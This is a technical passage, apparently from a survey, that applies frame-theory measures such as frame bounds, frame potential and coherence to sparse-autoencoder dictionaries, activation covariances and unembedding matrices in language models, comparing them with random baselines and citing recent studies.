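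Random vectors can even be exactly tight and still have this problem. *Geometric Perspective on Concentration Phenomena in Frame Theory* studies how nearly equal the vector lengths are in tight frames drawn uniformly at random. One can make such a frame by taking a random d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, choosing an orthonormal basis for it, and writing the basis vectors as the rows of a d-by-n matrix. The columns then form a tight frame with A = B = 1, which has a perfect score on every measure of tightness but contains no information about any network. For 16,384 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the lengths vary by only 1.4%, and the largest absolute cosine is still about 0.11.

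The gap in coherence grows slowly with dimension. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, need a dictionary with up to dᵐ atoms for a fixed m. They note that direct random constructions give a coherence of order √(log d / d). They use a structured construction based on finite fields to remove the logarithm and get within a constant factor of 1/√d.

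At realistic sizes, the difference matters for recovering features. A coherence guarantee collected by Bajwa and Pezeshki ensures that standard sparse decoding recovers every combination of up to four features from a random dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary at the Welch bound, the limit would be 26 features. The recovery theorem for random combinations of features, with a 1% allowed failure probability, needs a coherence below about 0.05 at both sizes. Both random dictionaries have too high a coherence for the theorem to apply. A coherence well below the random value would be much harder to attribute to chance than a Φ of 1.02.

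### Random atoms with the activations' covariance

The random baseline is isotropic, but activation vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Reconstructing them favors putting more atoms where they vary most. A dictionary whose Φ is well above the baseline may therefore have learned features, or it may only have matched the covariance of the activations. A stricter baseline, which uses random atoms drawn with that same covariance, separates these explanations.

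Let C be the activation covariance, and draw n atoms from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The expected frame operator is nC. With enough atoms, S therefore resembles the covariance, with the same principal directions and nearly proportional eigenvalues, and B/A approaches the condition number of C. The expected frame potential is approximately

Φ ≈ d/PR(C) + d/n,

where PR(C) is the participation ratio of the covariance. The first term comes from the uneven shape of the data and the second from random sampling. If the activations vary equally in all directions, PR(C) = d and the formula returns the ordinary baseline, apart from a term of size 1/n.

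Suppose, for example, that activations in 768 dimensions have a participation ratio of 100. A covariance-matched dictionary of 32,000 atoms then has a Φ of about 7.7, whereas the isotropic baseline is 1.02. A trained dictionary with a Φ of 3 would fall between these baselines, so its atoms would cover the space less evenly than random directions do but more evenly than the activations do.

The random atoms should have the same lengths as the trained ones. Rescaling them to unit length reduces the weight of dominant directions, because atoms with large components in those directions tend to be long. If one direction has half of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over hundreds of others, rescaling lowers that direction's share of the trace of S from 50% to about 34%. The effect is small when the participation ratio of the covariance is large.

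A dictionary that differs from the matched null has some structure beyond the covariance, though not necessarily interpretable features. If it agrees with the null, its frame operator S gives no evidence of such structure, but individual atoms could still be meaningful, since very different sets of vectors can have the same S.

### Toy models fill their dimensions

Small networks trained on artificial data provide a third reference, because their feature directions are known. Ivanov and colleagues trained the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on 1,024 equally important features. They used 32 values of the hidden dimension d from 16 to 512, 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99, and two random seeds for each combination, for a total of 3,200 runs. In each run, they added up the features' dimensionalities Dᵢ, the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies. The sum was always close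 to d, but fell slightly short when features were very sparse.

If the sum equals d exactly, it determines a good deal about the geometry. The proof compares Dᵢ with the leverage hᵢ = wᵢᵀS⁻¹wᵢ, assuming that the features span the space:

1. Write ‖wᵢ‖² as the inner product of S^(1/2)wᵢ and S^(−1/2)wᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀSwᵢ)(wᵢᵀS⁻¹wᵢ).
2. Dividing by wᵢᵀSwᵢ turns this into Dᵢ ≤ hᵢ.
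3. The leverages add up to the trace of S⁻¹S, which is d. If the dimensionalities also add up to d, then Dᵢ = hᵢ for every feature.
4. Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires the two vectors in step 1 to be parallel. This means that Swᵢ is a multiple of wᵢ, so each feature lies in a single eigenspace of S.

Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features form perpendicular clusters, each tight on its own subspace but possibly with a different eigenvalue.

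In toy models, a cluster of p unit vectors that is tight in k dimensions has eigenvalue p/k, and each vector has dimensionality k/p. The eigenvalue is 4/3 for a tetrahedron and 5/2 for a pentagon. If a dictionary consists of equal numbers of tetrahedra and pentagons in perpendicular subspaces, its vectors' dimensionalities add up to the dimension of the space, but its B/A is 1.875 and its Φ is 1.10. That B/A is almost the same as for 32,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions, though the toy dictionary has only 1.8 atoms per dimension. A large random dictionary with the same number of atoms per dimension has a B/A of about 47 and a Φ of 1.56.

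Dimensionality also doesn't capture differences within a cluster. Ivanov and colleagues point out that eight vectors at the corners of a cube and eight at the corners of a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) both have Dᵢ = 3/8, but only the antiprism appears in trained toy models. The cube has four pairs of opposite vectors, so its coherence is 1.

Scherlis and colleagues analyse a model that squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU, and find that features share dimensions in one large block rather than many small shapes. Their formulas for the optimum also give the frame bounds. All features that share dimensions have the same eigenvalue λ, while a feature important enough to get its own dimension has an eigenvalue equal to its importance, which is larger than λ.

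In one example, six features are represented in three dimensions, and one feature is three times as important as each of the others. The features have a kurtosis of 10 (kurtosis measures how heavy-tailed their values are, and it is high for sparse features). The important feature gets its own dimension with eigenvalue 3, and the other five share a plane with eigenvalue 1.875. The capacities add up to 3, so no space is wasted, but the frame is loose, with a B/A of 1.6, because one feature is more important than the rest.

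### Checking the full sum against random vectors

Ivanov and colleagues don't report a random baseline for the sum of dimensionalities, but it is easy to estimate. For random unit vectors, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the features add up to about 1 + (n − 1)/d. Each Dᵢ is therefore close to d/(n + d − 1), and the sum is roughly

nd/(n + d − 1).

As a fraction of d, the random sum is n/(n + d − 1), which is close to 1 when there are many features per dimension. With 1,024 features in 16 dimensions, random vectors have a sum of about 15.8, so a trained model with a sum near 16 has barely improved on them by this measure. With 512 dimensions, the random sum is about 342, so a sum near 512 shows that training has organised the features. Random directions reach at least 80% of the maximum in half of the 32 hidden sizes in the sweep, those up to 256 dimensions.

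Even in the larger models, a full sum does not prove superposition, because a network that represents d features at right angles and drops the rest also has a sum of d. To learn from the sum how features share space, one also needs to count the features that the network represents.

Moving from an exact sum to an approximate one is a further difficulty. Ivanov and colleagues define the slack of a feature as 1 − Dᵢ/hᵢ, which is zero when the feature lies in one eigenspace. They prove that if the sum falls short of d by a fraction ε, features with slack of at least τ account for at most a fraction ε/τ of the total leverage. If the shortfall is 1%, features with slack of at least 10% account for at most 10% of the total leverage.

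However, a feature can have small slack without lying in one eigenspace. Another of their theorems limits the slack of a feature spread over eigenvalues between a and b to ((b − a)/(b + a))², which is small whenever a and b are fairly close. The eigenvalues of the random dictionary with 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions run from about 29.8 to 55.6, so no atom can have a slack above about 9%, even though a typical atom is spread over all the eigenspaces. In a nearly tight dictionary, a sum close to d is almost automatic, so it is weak evidence of clusters.

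Ivanov and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the toy models. For all 3,276,800 features in the sweep, they measured how much of each feature's squared length lay in its main eigenspace. They also tested a prediction of the theorem, that Dᵢ is proportional to ‖wᵢ‖² within a cluster, with slope 1/λ. The fit was closer at low sparsity, where features interfere more often. Features at high sparsity were more spread out over the spectrum, which agrees with the slightly lower sums there.

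The paper also partly explains why the clusters persist. For sufficiently symmetric tight frames whose features are equally sparse, gradient descent can change the eigenvalues of S but doesn't move features between eigenspaces. That makes the arrangement a fixed point of this part of the dynamics. The paper leaves it as a hypothesis that the arrangement is stable, meaning that it returns after a small disturbance.

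Ivanov and colleagues verified that the sum of dimensionalities reaches d only in toy models, which they note are unusually simple because the encoder and decoder share one matrix. For large networks, they cite Martin and Mahoney, who found that the spectra of weight matrices move away from the Marchenko–Pastur law during training and develop heavy tails. They take this to suggest that features in large networks may also each settle into a single eigenspace, but nobody has measured this directly. The sum would be a weak test in wide dictionaries, because random atoms reach about 2,020 of 2,304 in the first example above and 750 of 768 in the second.

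## Activation covariance

A tight set of activation samples would have the same mean squared activity in every direction. The studies below report effective ranks, participation ratios or counts of principal components. None reports the frame-bound ratio B/A, so the ratios in this section are limits calculated from those numbers.

### What the mean does

Suppose that activations have mean m and vary equally in every direction around it, so that their covariance is s²I. The uncentred operator is then s²I + mmᵀ. Its eigenvalue is s² + ‖m‖² along m and s² in every perpendicular direction, so

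B/A = 1 + ‖m‖²/s².

After centring, the same activations have a ratio of exactly 1. The effect is large in high dimensions because s² is the variance in only one direction. If the mean accounts for a fraction f of the average squared length, the uncentred frame potential is Φ = 1 + (d − 1)f². In 4,096 dimensions with f = 10%, B/A is 456 and Φ is 42. With f = 1%, B/A is 42 but Φ is only 1.4.

The centred reading describes how activations differ from each other, while the uncentred reading also includes what they have in common. Comparisons between samples can hold under either reading. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compares the variety of model answers under different prompt phrasings. Every phrasing that beat the baseline with centring also beat it without centring, though the uncentred values were smaller.

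The covariance could also be centered on averages more specific than the global mean. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses averages for each type of token to predict the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between positions in a text. On ordinary web text, the mean cosine between predicted and actual output was 0.71 in GPT-2 and 0.53 in Gemma-2-2B. Much of a head's output can therefore be predicted from which tokens are present, and a covariance taken around these predictions would describe only what the context adds.

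### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

The attention and MLP blocks in a transformer layer each add their output to the residual stream, the activation vector that passes from layer to layer. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million activation vectors each from the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. For each set, they subtracted the mean and computed the effective rank from the singular values. The effective rank was about 60% of the dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This pattern held across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, across four model families, and on web text, code and scientific papers.

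Their additional measurements, all from middle layers, depart from these round figures in places. The table gives effective rank as a percentage of d.

| Model | Text | d | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | English mix | 768 | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | English mix | 768 | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B | English mix | 2,560 | 65% | 88% | 91% |
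| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 4,096 | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | GitHub code | 4,096 | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | English mix | 2,560 | 44% | 58% | 39% |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output, so the 90% figure does not hold for all transformers.

A second measurement bounds B/A. Wang and colleagues found that 74.7% of the singular values for attention outputs are larger than 1% of the largest, as are all of those for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Eigenvalues are the squares of singular values, so about a quarter of the directions in the attention output have less than a ten-thousandth of the largest variance, and B/A is above 10,000. For MLP outputs and the residual stream, the result implies only that B/A is below 10,000.

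The effective rank gives a lower limit on B/A. In the earlier conversion, an effective rank of 0.9d implied a ratio of at least 1.92 between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues computed effective rank from singular values, so the same limit applies to the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. B/A is the square of that ratio, so it is at least 3.7. For an effective rank of 0.6d, B/A is at least about 20.

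For the sites with an effective rank of 90%, B/A is therefore between 3.7 and 10,000. The upper end of that range is plausible. If one singular value is 100 and the other 4,095 are 1, the effective rank is still 92% of the dimension, but the strong direction accounts for 71% of the variance, the participation ratio is 2 and B/A is 10,000. An effective rank of 90% is therefore not evidence that the activation space is close to a tight frame.

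Wang and colleagues also tested how many principal directions the model needs at one site. Deleting the whole activation there lowers performance, and they measured how much of that loss they could recover by keeping only the highest-variance directions. For attention outputs, keeping 39.1% of the dimensions recovered more than 99% of the loss. The same recovery required 95.3% of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream, so even low-variance directions matter to the predictions in those two cases.

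The output projection W_O, which maps the heads' combined outputs Z into the residual stream, is part of the explanation. The variance of the attention output along a unit vector e is ‖v‖² times the variance of Z along the direction of v, where v = W_O e. Wang and colleagues plotted these two factors for every principal direction. The head outputs largely determine the high-variance end of the spectrum, while the projection causes most of the decline at the low-variance end. They suggest that the heads write into overlapping subspaces. In a standard transformer, the dimensions of these subspaces add up to exactly d, so any overlap leaves some directions with little or no variance.

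### Low effective rank and dead features

Llama Scope is a public set of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues compared the dead features in its 32,768-atom autoencoders with the effective ranks of the activations. They counted a feature as dead if it never fired on 10 million tokens. The attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers had low effective rank and the most dead features.

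They then trained their own autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents. With 32,768 atoms and 32 active latents per input, 80% of features were dead for the attention output of layer 15 and 46% for its residual stream. With 128 active latents, the figures were 26% and 0.1%. Attention outputs consistently had more dead features, but effective rank can't be the whole cause. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, 3,611 and 3,634, yet with 32 active latents, 46% of features were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23.

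To make the random initial atoms fit the data better, Wang and colleagues projected them onto the 768 strongest principal directions of the activations and set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder. For the layer-15 attention output, with 32,768 atoms and 50 active latents, the average number of dead features fell from 16,144 to 4, and the normalised reconstruction error fell from 0.334 to 0.317. Projecting onto random subspaces instead made training worse, so the improvement came from matching the data rather than from using fewer dimensions.

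With a million atoms, dead features fell from 87% to below 1%, but this also required replacing the usual optimiser with SparseAdam, which updates an atom's momentum only when its latent fires. At that scale, the new initialisation alone left more dead features than the standard remedy, an extra loss term that encourages unused latents to fire. The initialisation also made little difference for the residual stream, or when training started with many active latents and gradually reduced their number. Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open, though elsewhere they call low rank a key cause of dead features.

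The successful initialisation is far from a tight frame. Its atoms have no component in 3,328 of the 4,096 dimensions, so B/A is infinite and Φ is about 5.5, compared with 1.125 for random atoms in the full space.

Ordinary training also seems to end far from tightness at this site. Wang and colleagues measured the cosines between live atoms and the "dead subspace", the directions in which the attention output hardly varies. Of 10,371 live atoms trained from a standard initialisation, 98% had a cosine below 0.05 and none reached 0.15. Suppose that this subspace consists of the 1,036 or so directions below the 1% threshold. A random direction would then have a cosine of about 0.5 with it. Scaled to unit length, the live atoms have an average eigenvalue of at most 0.027 in those directions, against 2.53 over the whole space, so their B/A is at least about 95. That is a calculation from binned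 cosines and an assumed subspace size, not a measurement of the frame bounds. (Dead atoms would change the figure for the full dictionary, as a later section explains.)

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose norms were more than five standard deviations from the mean, because rare outliers can inflate the variance in some directions. In many language models these outliers are systematic. They include massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions (typically the first token of a text), and outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with unusually large values.

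Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one massive activation is enough to dominate the spectrum. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. The frame operator's response in that direction is M + αR, so its largest eigenvalue is at least that large. At most (1 − α)R remains for the other d − 1 directions, and hence

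B/A ≥ (d − 1)(M + αR)/((1 − α)R).

Suppose that every text in a sample has 1,000 tokens and begins with the same activation, 100 times as long as the others. The direction of that activation then accounts for at least 91% of the total squared length, and in 4,096 dimensions B/A is at least 41,000. Centring removes only about 0.1% of the large activation's contribution, because it occurs at one position in a thousand and so has little effect on the mean.

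Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed the effect in six models on 7,500 maths problems. When the first token's norm jumped by a factor of a thousand or more, usually within the first few layers, the entropy of the spectrum fell in the same layer. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, their theoretical limit on the entropy nearly equalled the measured value. They also removed the cause. In LLaMA3 8B they deleted the first MLP block's contribution to the first token, which kept its norm within twice that of other tokens. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. (The plots show normalised entropy, while the text gives bits, so it is hard to convert the change into a number of directions.)

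The spikes are difficult to prevent by changing a model's design. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, where the first token's activation grows abruptly and becomes nearly identical across inputs. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output. The first-token outlier reappeared inside that channel, and pressure to make the channel sparse made the outlier stronger.

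Whether a published spectrum looks flat can therefore depend on which positions are sampled. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance of activations at selected words in English sentences. In the middle layer, the count was 2,051 of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1 for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The low counts coincided with outlier dimensions. The largest absolute activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30–40 in Llama.

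Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a first-token activation with a very large norm in LLaMA3 8B, so Llama does have massive activations. Li and Subramani probably didn't see them because they recorded activations only on words. If a model receives a special marker at the start of each text, the massive activation can occur on that marker, which their sample excludes. If there is no marker, it may occur on the first word.

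Both sets of measurements include GPT-2 small. Li and Subramani found that one direction had at least 90% of the variance in the model's middle layer, while Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of 656 out of 768 in the residual stream after removing activations with extreme norms. The choice of measure can't explain all of this difference, because in 768 dimensions a spectrum with 90% of its variance in one direction has an effective rank of at most 552, even if the rest is flat. The samples must have had different spectra. The outlier filter is the obvious possible cause, though the texts also differed.

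Participation ratios, which are more sensitive to strong directions, are low in the residual stream. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with 768 dimensions and measured the centred covariance at every layer. The participation ratio fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. A value of 10 means that Φ is about 77 and B/A is at least 300. The late rise also fits the finding by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that other tokens grow in the last layers until the first token is less than ten times as long as they are.

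### Sample size and the smallest eigenvalues

A finite sample makes even perfectly isotropic activations look like a loose frame. The random baseline for dictionaries applies, with the number of samples N in place of the number of atoms, so B/A is about ((1 + r)/(1 − r))² with r = √(d/N). In 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 samples give a ratio of 21, 100,000 give 2.3 and 10 million give 1.08. With fewer samples than dimensions, the ratio is infinite. If the true covariance isn't isotropic, the sample B/A can be higher or lower than the true B/A by at most roughly the same factor, provided that the samples are independent and close to normally distributed.

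Real activations meet neither condition fully. Positions in the same document are correlated, so 10 million tokens contain less information than 10 million independent draws. A direction that matters for one token in a million would have about ten relevant examples in such a sample. Still, Wang and colleagues have good evidence that they used enough data. They repeated the analysis of one attention output on five separate sets of 10 million tokens. The effective rank averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and no singular value varied by more than 0.5%.

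Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal rounding errors, because they recur in every sample. Wang and colleagues note that their 1% threshold matches the resolution of bfloat16, the number format many models run in. Singular values below that threshold may partly reflect rounding, so a B/A far above 10,000 measured on bfloat16 activations needs checking in higher precision.

Small samples also affect less sensitive measures, such as the participation ratio. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured eight models with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts. The ranking by participation ratio from 10 prompts had almost no correlation with the ranking from 1,000, but 100 prompts were enough to reproduce the 1,000-prompt ranking. Absolute values were less stable. For Qwen-14B, the participation ratio fell from 0.7% to 0.4% of its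 maximum between 100 and 1,000 prompts, which raises the minimum Φ from about 140 to 250. Using different text changed participation ratios by up to a factor of three.

### Whether a flatter spectrum is more useful

A perfectly tight set of activations can be useless. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, prove this with an encoder whose input contains a target text and independent Gaussian noise. If the encoder passes on only the noise, its output has identity covariance and contains no information about the text. Their experiments show a milder version of the problem. Two trained encoders had nearly the same effective rank, but when they were used to match heavily corrupted texts to clean ones, one ranked the correct match first for 13.5% of the texts and the other for 98.8%.

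If the information is present, the benefit of a flatter spectrum depends on where the target lies. Santoso and colleagues analyse ridge regression, a linear readout with a penalty μ on large coefficients. If the target has coefficient θᵢ on the i-th principal direction, after scaling each direction to unit variance, the excess error is

μ² Σᵢ θᵢ²/(λᵢ + μ)².

The penalty increases the error most for targets along directions with little variance. In two dimensions with μ = 1, changing the eigenvalues from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8) lowers B/A from 9 to 1.5. The error for a target along the weaker direction falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the error for a target along the stronger direction rises from 0.13 to 0.21. Equal eigenvalues minimise the error for the worst target, so they are a sensible choice when the later use is unknown. As μ approaches zero, these differences in error disappear, which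 agrees with the earlier result that an unrestricted linear readout gains nothing from tightness.

A score computed only from eigenvalues can't show which directions affect a model's predictions most. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) shows that IsoScore*, a widely used measure of isotropy, depends on the eigenvalues only through the formula for the participation ratio. Two sets of activations whose covariances have the same eigenvalues therefore get the same score, even if their eigenvectors are entirely different. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) perturbed hidden states and measured the change in the model's predictions. Perturbations in the most sensitive directions changed the predictions by orders of magnitude more than equally large ones in other directions, and the effective number of sensitive directions was far below the hidden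 dimension.

Little evidence suggests that language models with flatter activation spectra perform better. In the eight models that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, participation ratio and effective rank correlated negatively with scores on three benchmarks. None of these correlations was significant, and model size may explain some of them, since larger models tended to have lower participation ratios and higher scores.

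Which layers work best depends on the task. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that embedding tasks, such as classification and retrieval, worked 10–20% better with activations from the compressed middle layers than with those from early or late layers. Next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. Li and Subramani could still read grammatical features such as tense and number from layers where one direction accounted for over 90% of the variance, but changing those features by adding a vector to the activations was less effective in the strongly compressed layers.

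Oskin's experiments come closest to a causal test because they changed the geometry during training. Training every layer to predict the next token directly cut the participation ratio in the first part of the network from about 25 to 14, but perplexity and two language benchmarks stayed within the baseline range. Inserting a fixed rotation between two layers roughly doubled the participation ratio, again at baseline quality. These averages cover only runs that converged, and Oskin rejected models whose activations had collapsed to a few directions. In one set of runs, an added loss term required early layers to stay perpendicular to the output directions, and six of eight models failed because they met this requirement by losing dimensions.

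## Unembedding matrices

The rows of an unembedding matrix, one per token, stay fixed once training ends, so measuring their frame bounds requires no sample of text. However, very different matrices can produce identical predictions, and their frame-bound ratios can differ by any factor.

### The shift ambiguity

The score of token i is wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and h is the final hidden state after normalisation. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Adding the same vector c to every row adds c·h to every score. This multiplies every exponential by e^(c·h), which cancels in the division, so the predicted probabilities stay the same for every h.

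Adding the same vector to every row changes the frame operator. Let S_c be the frame operator of the centred rows (the rows minus their mean). As with activations, a non-zero mean strengthens a single direction. If the centred rows have length 1 and form a tight frame in d dimensions, a mean of length r gives B/A = 1 + dr². In 2,048 dimensions, a mean of length 0.5 gives a ratio of 513, and a mean of length 10 gives about 205,000. A mean along the weakest direction of S_c can also make a loose set look tighter, because it raises the lower bound A, though never above the second-smallest eigenvalue of S_c.

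Centring the rows removes this freedom. hᵀS_c h is the sum of the squared deviations of the scores from their mean, which equals the sum of squared score differences over all pairs of tokens, divided by the number of tokens. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the centred operator describes something that affects the predictions.

In trained models, the mean row of the unembedding matrix is offset from zero. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) attributes this offset to Adam, the usual optimiser, citing a 2025 analysis by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk. The loss gradient for row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of token i and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent would not change the mean row.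 Adam divides each step by the typical size of that weight's past gradients, which differs between frequent and rare tokens, so the steps no longer sum to zero.

The offset is harmless only in exact arithmetic. In practice, larger scores have larger rounding errors, which can destabilise training. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and, in one variant, subtracted the unembedding matrix's mean row from every row after each step. In the largest model with separate input and output matrices, this reduced the gap between the average loss across learning rates and the loss at the best learning rate from 0.41 to 0.06.

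They also cite earlier work that found token vectors to be nearly isotropic around their centre. The spectra described below are less even than "nearly isotropic" suggests.

### Folding in the final normalisation

Just before the unembedding, a language model rescales its hidden state to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate j by a learned gain γⱼ. Multiplying γⱼ by 10 and dividing column j of the unembedding by 10 leaves every score unchanged, so the frame bounds of the stored matrix are partly arbitrary. Multiplying each column by its gain before computing S removes this ambiguity. If the stored rows form a tight frame but one gain is 0.1 and the others are 1, the correction raises the ratio of the upper to the lower frame bound from 1 to 100.

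Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the hidden state's coordinates. The state then has no component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), so the rows' components in that direction don't affect the scores. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) folds the gain into the rows, centres them and drops this direction, which leaves 2,047 of Pythia-1B's 2,048 dimensions. Models with RMSNorm, such as Llama and Qwen, skip the subtraction and keep all d dimensions.

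In two Qwen3 models, Xu found that a few gains close to zero produce directions with almost no effect on the scores. The 8-billion-parameter model has two such directions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model has three. Their singular values are below 5% of the median for the weakest twentieth of directions. Together with Xu's figures for that twentieth, this puts B/A above 480 in both models. A few coordinates with near-zero gains can therefore determine the ratio, so it helps to report it with and without them.

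### Which tokens count, and how much

An unembedding usually has some rows that hardly affect the model's predictions. Some are padding, added to round the vocabulary up to a convenient size, and others belong to tokens that almost never occur in the training text. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a study of how models encode token frequencies, restricts its analysis to the most frequent tokens for this reason. Xu keeps every row, although padding rows receive an average probability below 3 in 10 million.

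Such rows can have a large effect if they lie close together. The gradient formula gives a reason to expect this, because a token that is never the correct answer always receives the gradient pᵢh, so training pushes all such tokens away from the same hidden states. Qwen3-8B's unembedding has 151,936 rows in 4,096 dimensions. If a matrix of that shape were tight and its rows had length 1 after centring, each eigenvalue would be about 37. Adding 300 rows that share one position at a distance of 1 from the mean would raise a single eigenvalue by 300 and B/A from 1 to about 9. These 300 rows would make up only 0.2% of the matrix and have practically no influence on predictions.

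Longer rows also contribute more to the frame operator S. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots row length against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. The output rows get longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in the sample text, then get shorter for the most common tokens. So S gives extra weight to tokens of middling frequency.

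Scaling every row to length 1 gives each token equal weight only if the rows are centred first. Otherwise the offset affects the lengths and angles. The scaled rows no longer produce the model's scores, so their frame bounds describe the tokens' directions rather than the map the model applies.

Measurements of the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors at the start of the network, can't replace measurements of the unembedding matrix. Earlier research cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* found that frequent tokens have much shorter embedding vectors than rare ones, but the output rows in OLMo-1B don't follow this pattern. In models that learn the two matrices separately, *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal. Other models, including GPT-2, use one matrix for both. In OLMo-1B, the shared matrix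 closely resembled a separately trained output matrix.

### Overlaps that fall as 1/d

The broadest published measurement of unembedding overlaps comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), a study of why larger models have lower loss. Liu, Liu and Gore first trained a version of the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency and hidden dimensions from 8 to 1,024. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks weights slightly at each step. Negative weight decay instead pushed every feature vector towards length 1.

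With weak superposition, the network represented the most frequent features and dropped the rest. The loss was then roughly the total frequency of the dropped features, so how it fell with the dimension d depended on the data. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and most of the loss came from overlaps. The loss fell approximately as 1/d for three quite different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, because squared cosines between many vectors in d dimensions are typically about 1/d.

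Liu and colleagues also compared the toy features with the Welch bound. Among features with vectors longer than 1, the mean squared cosine was close to the minimum that only tight frames reach. This is weaker evidence of tightness than it appears, because random vectors also come close to the minimum. For 1,000 vectors in 50 dimensions, the minimum is 0.0190 and the random value is 0.0200, a difference that is hard to see on a logarithmic plot. In a separate check, the sizes of the overlaps usually varied less than among random vectors, which is evidence of more equal angles. The features with shorter vectors overlapped more than random ones would, so the whole toy dictionary could still be far from tight.

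They then treated the tokens of real models as features and the unembedding rows as their vectors. The models came from four families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), GPT-2 (four sizes) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). For each model, they scaled the rows to length 1 and computed the absolute cosine of every pair. The mean squared cosine fell roughly as 1/d. They also fitted the models' losses on four text collections with the formula

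loss = C/d^α + constant,

using one C and one α for all models and a separate constant for each combination of family and text collection. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1.

Neither result shows that the rows are close to tight. Random unit vectors also have a mean squared cosine of 1/d, and a much looser set could have 5/d. Tight, random and looser sets would all give parallel lines on a logarithmic plot, and the same exponent if overlaps determine the loss. The coefficient k, where the mean squared cosine is k/d, indicates how tight the rows are. By the conversion given earlier, Φ is very nearly k + d/n. The table applies this to GPT-2 small, which has 50,257 rows in 768 dimensions.

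| Coefficient k | Φ | B/A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 (tight) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 (random) | 1.02 | about 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.02 | at least 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.02 | at least 18 |

Liu and colleagues do not report the coefficient k. In their appendix, they describe the overlap data as quite noisy and say they did not fit a line to it. However, they computed the mean and variance of the absolute cosines for each model, which together give the mean squared cosine. Their code is also public, so k would be easy to recover.

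Even then, the coefficient would describe uncentred rows, because the procedure scales the rows without first subtracting their mean. If the mean cosine between rows is only 0.05, the mean squared cosine is at least 0.0025. In 4,096 dimensions, that is at least ten times the random value of 1/d, and all of the excess could come from an offset shared by all rows, which has no effect on predictions. Differences in this offset between models may explain some of the scatter.

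The offset also affects their argument that language models are in strong superposition. That argument relies on every token having a row of non-zero length when there are far more tokens than dimensions. Adding the same vector to every row can make all the lengths non-zero without changing any predictions, so the test would be more convincing on centred rows.

### How the spectra compare with random rows

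Xu's measurements avoid these problems by using centred rows with the gain folded in. In seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, the eigenvalues of the weakest 5% of directions average 0.31 to 0.41 times the overall mean, so B/A is at least 2.5 in every model.

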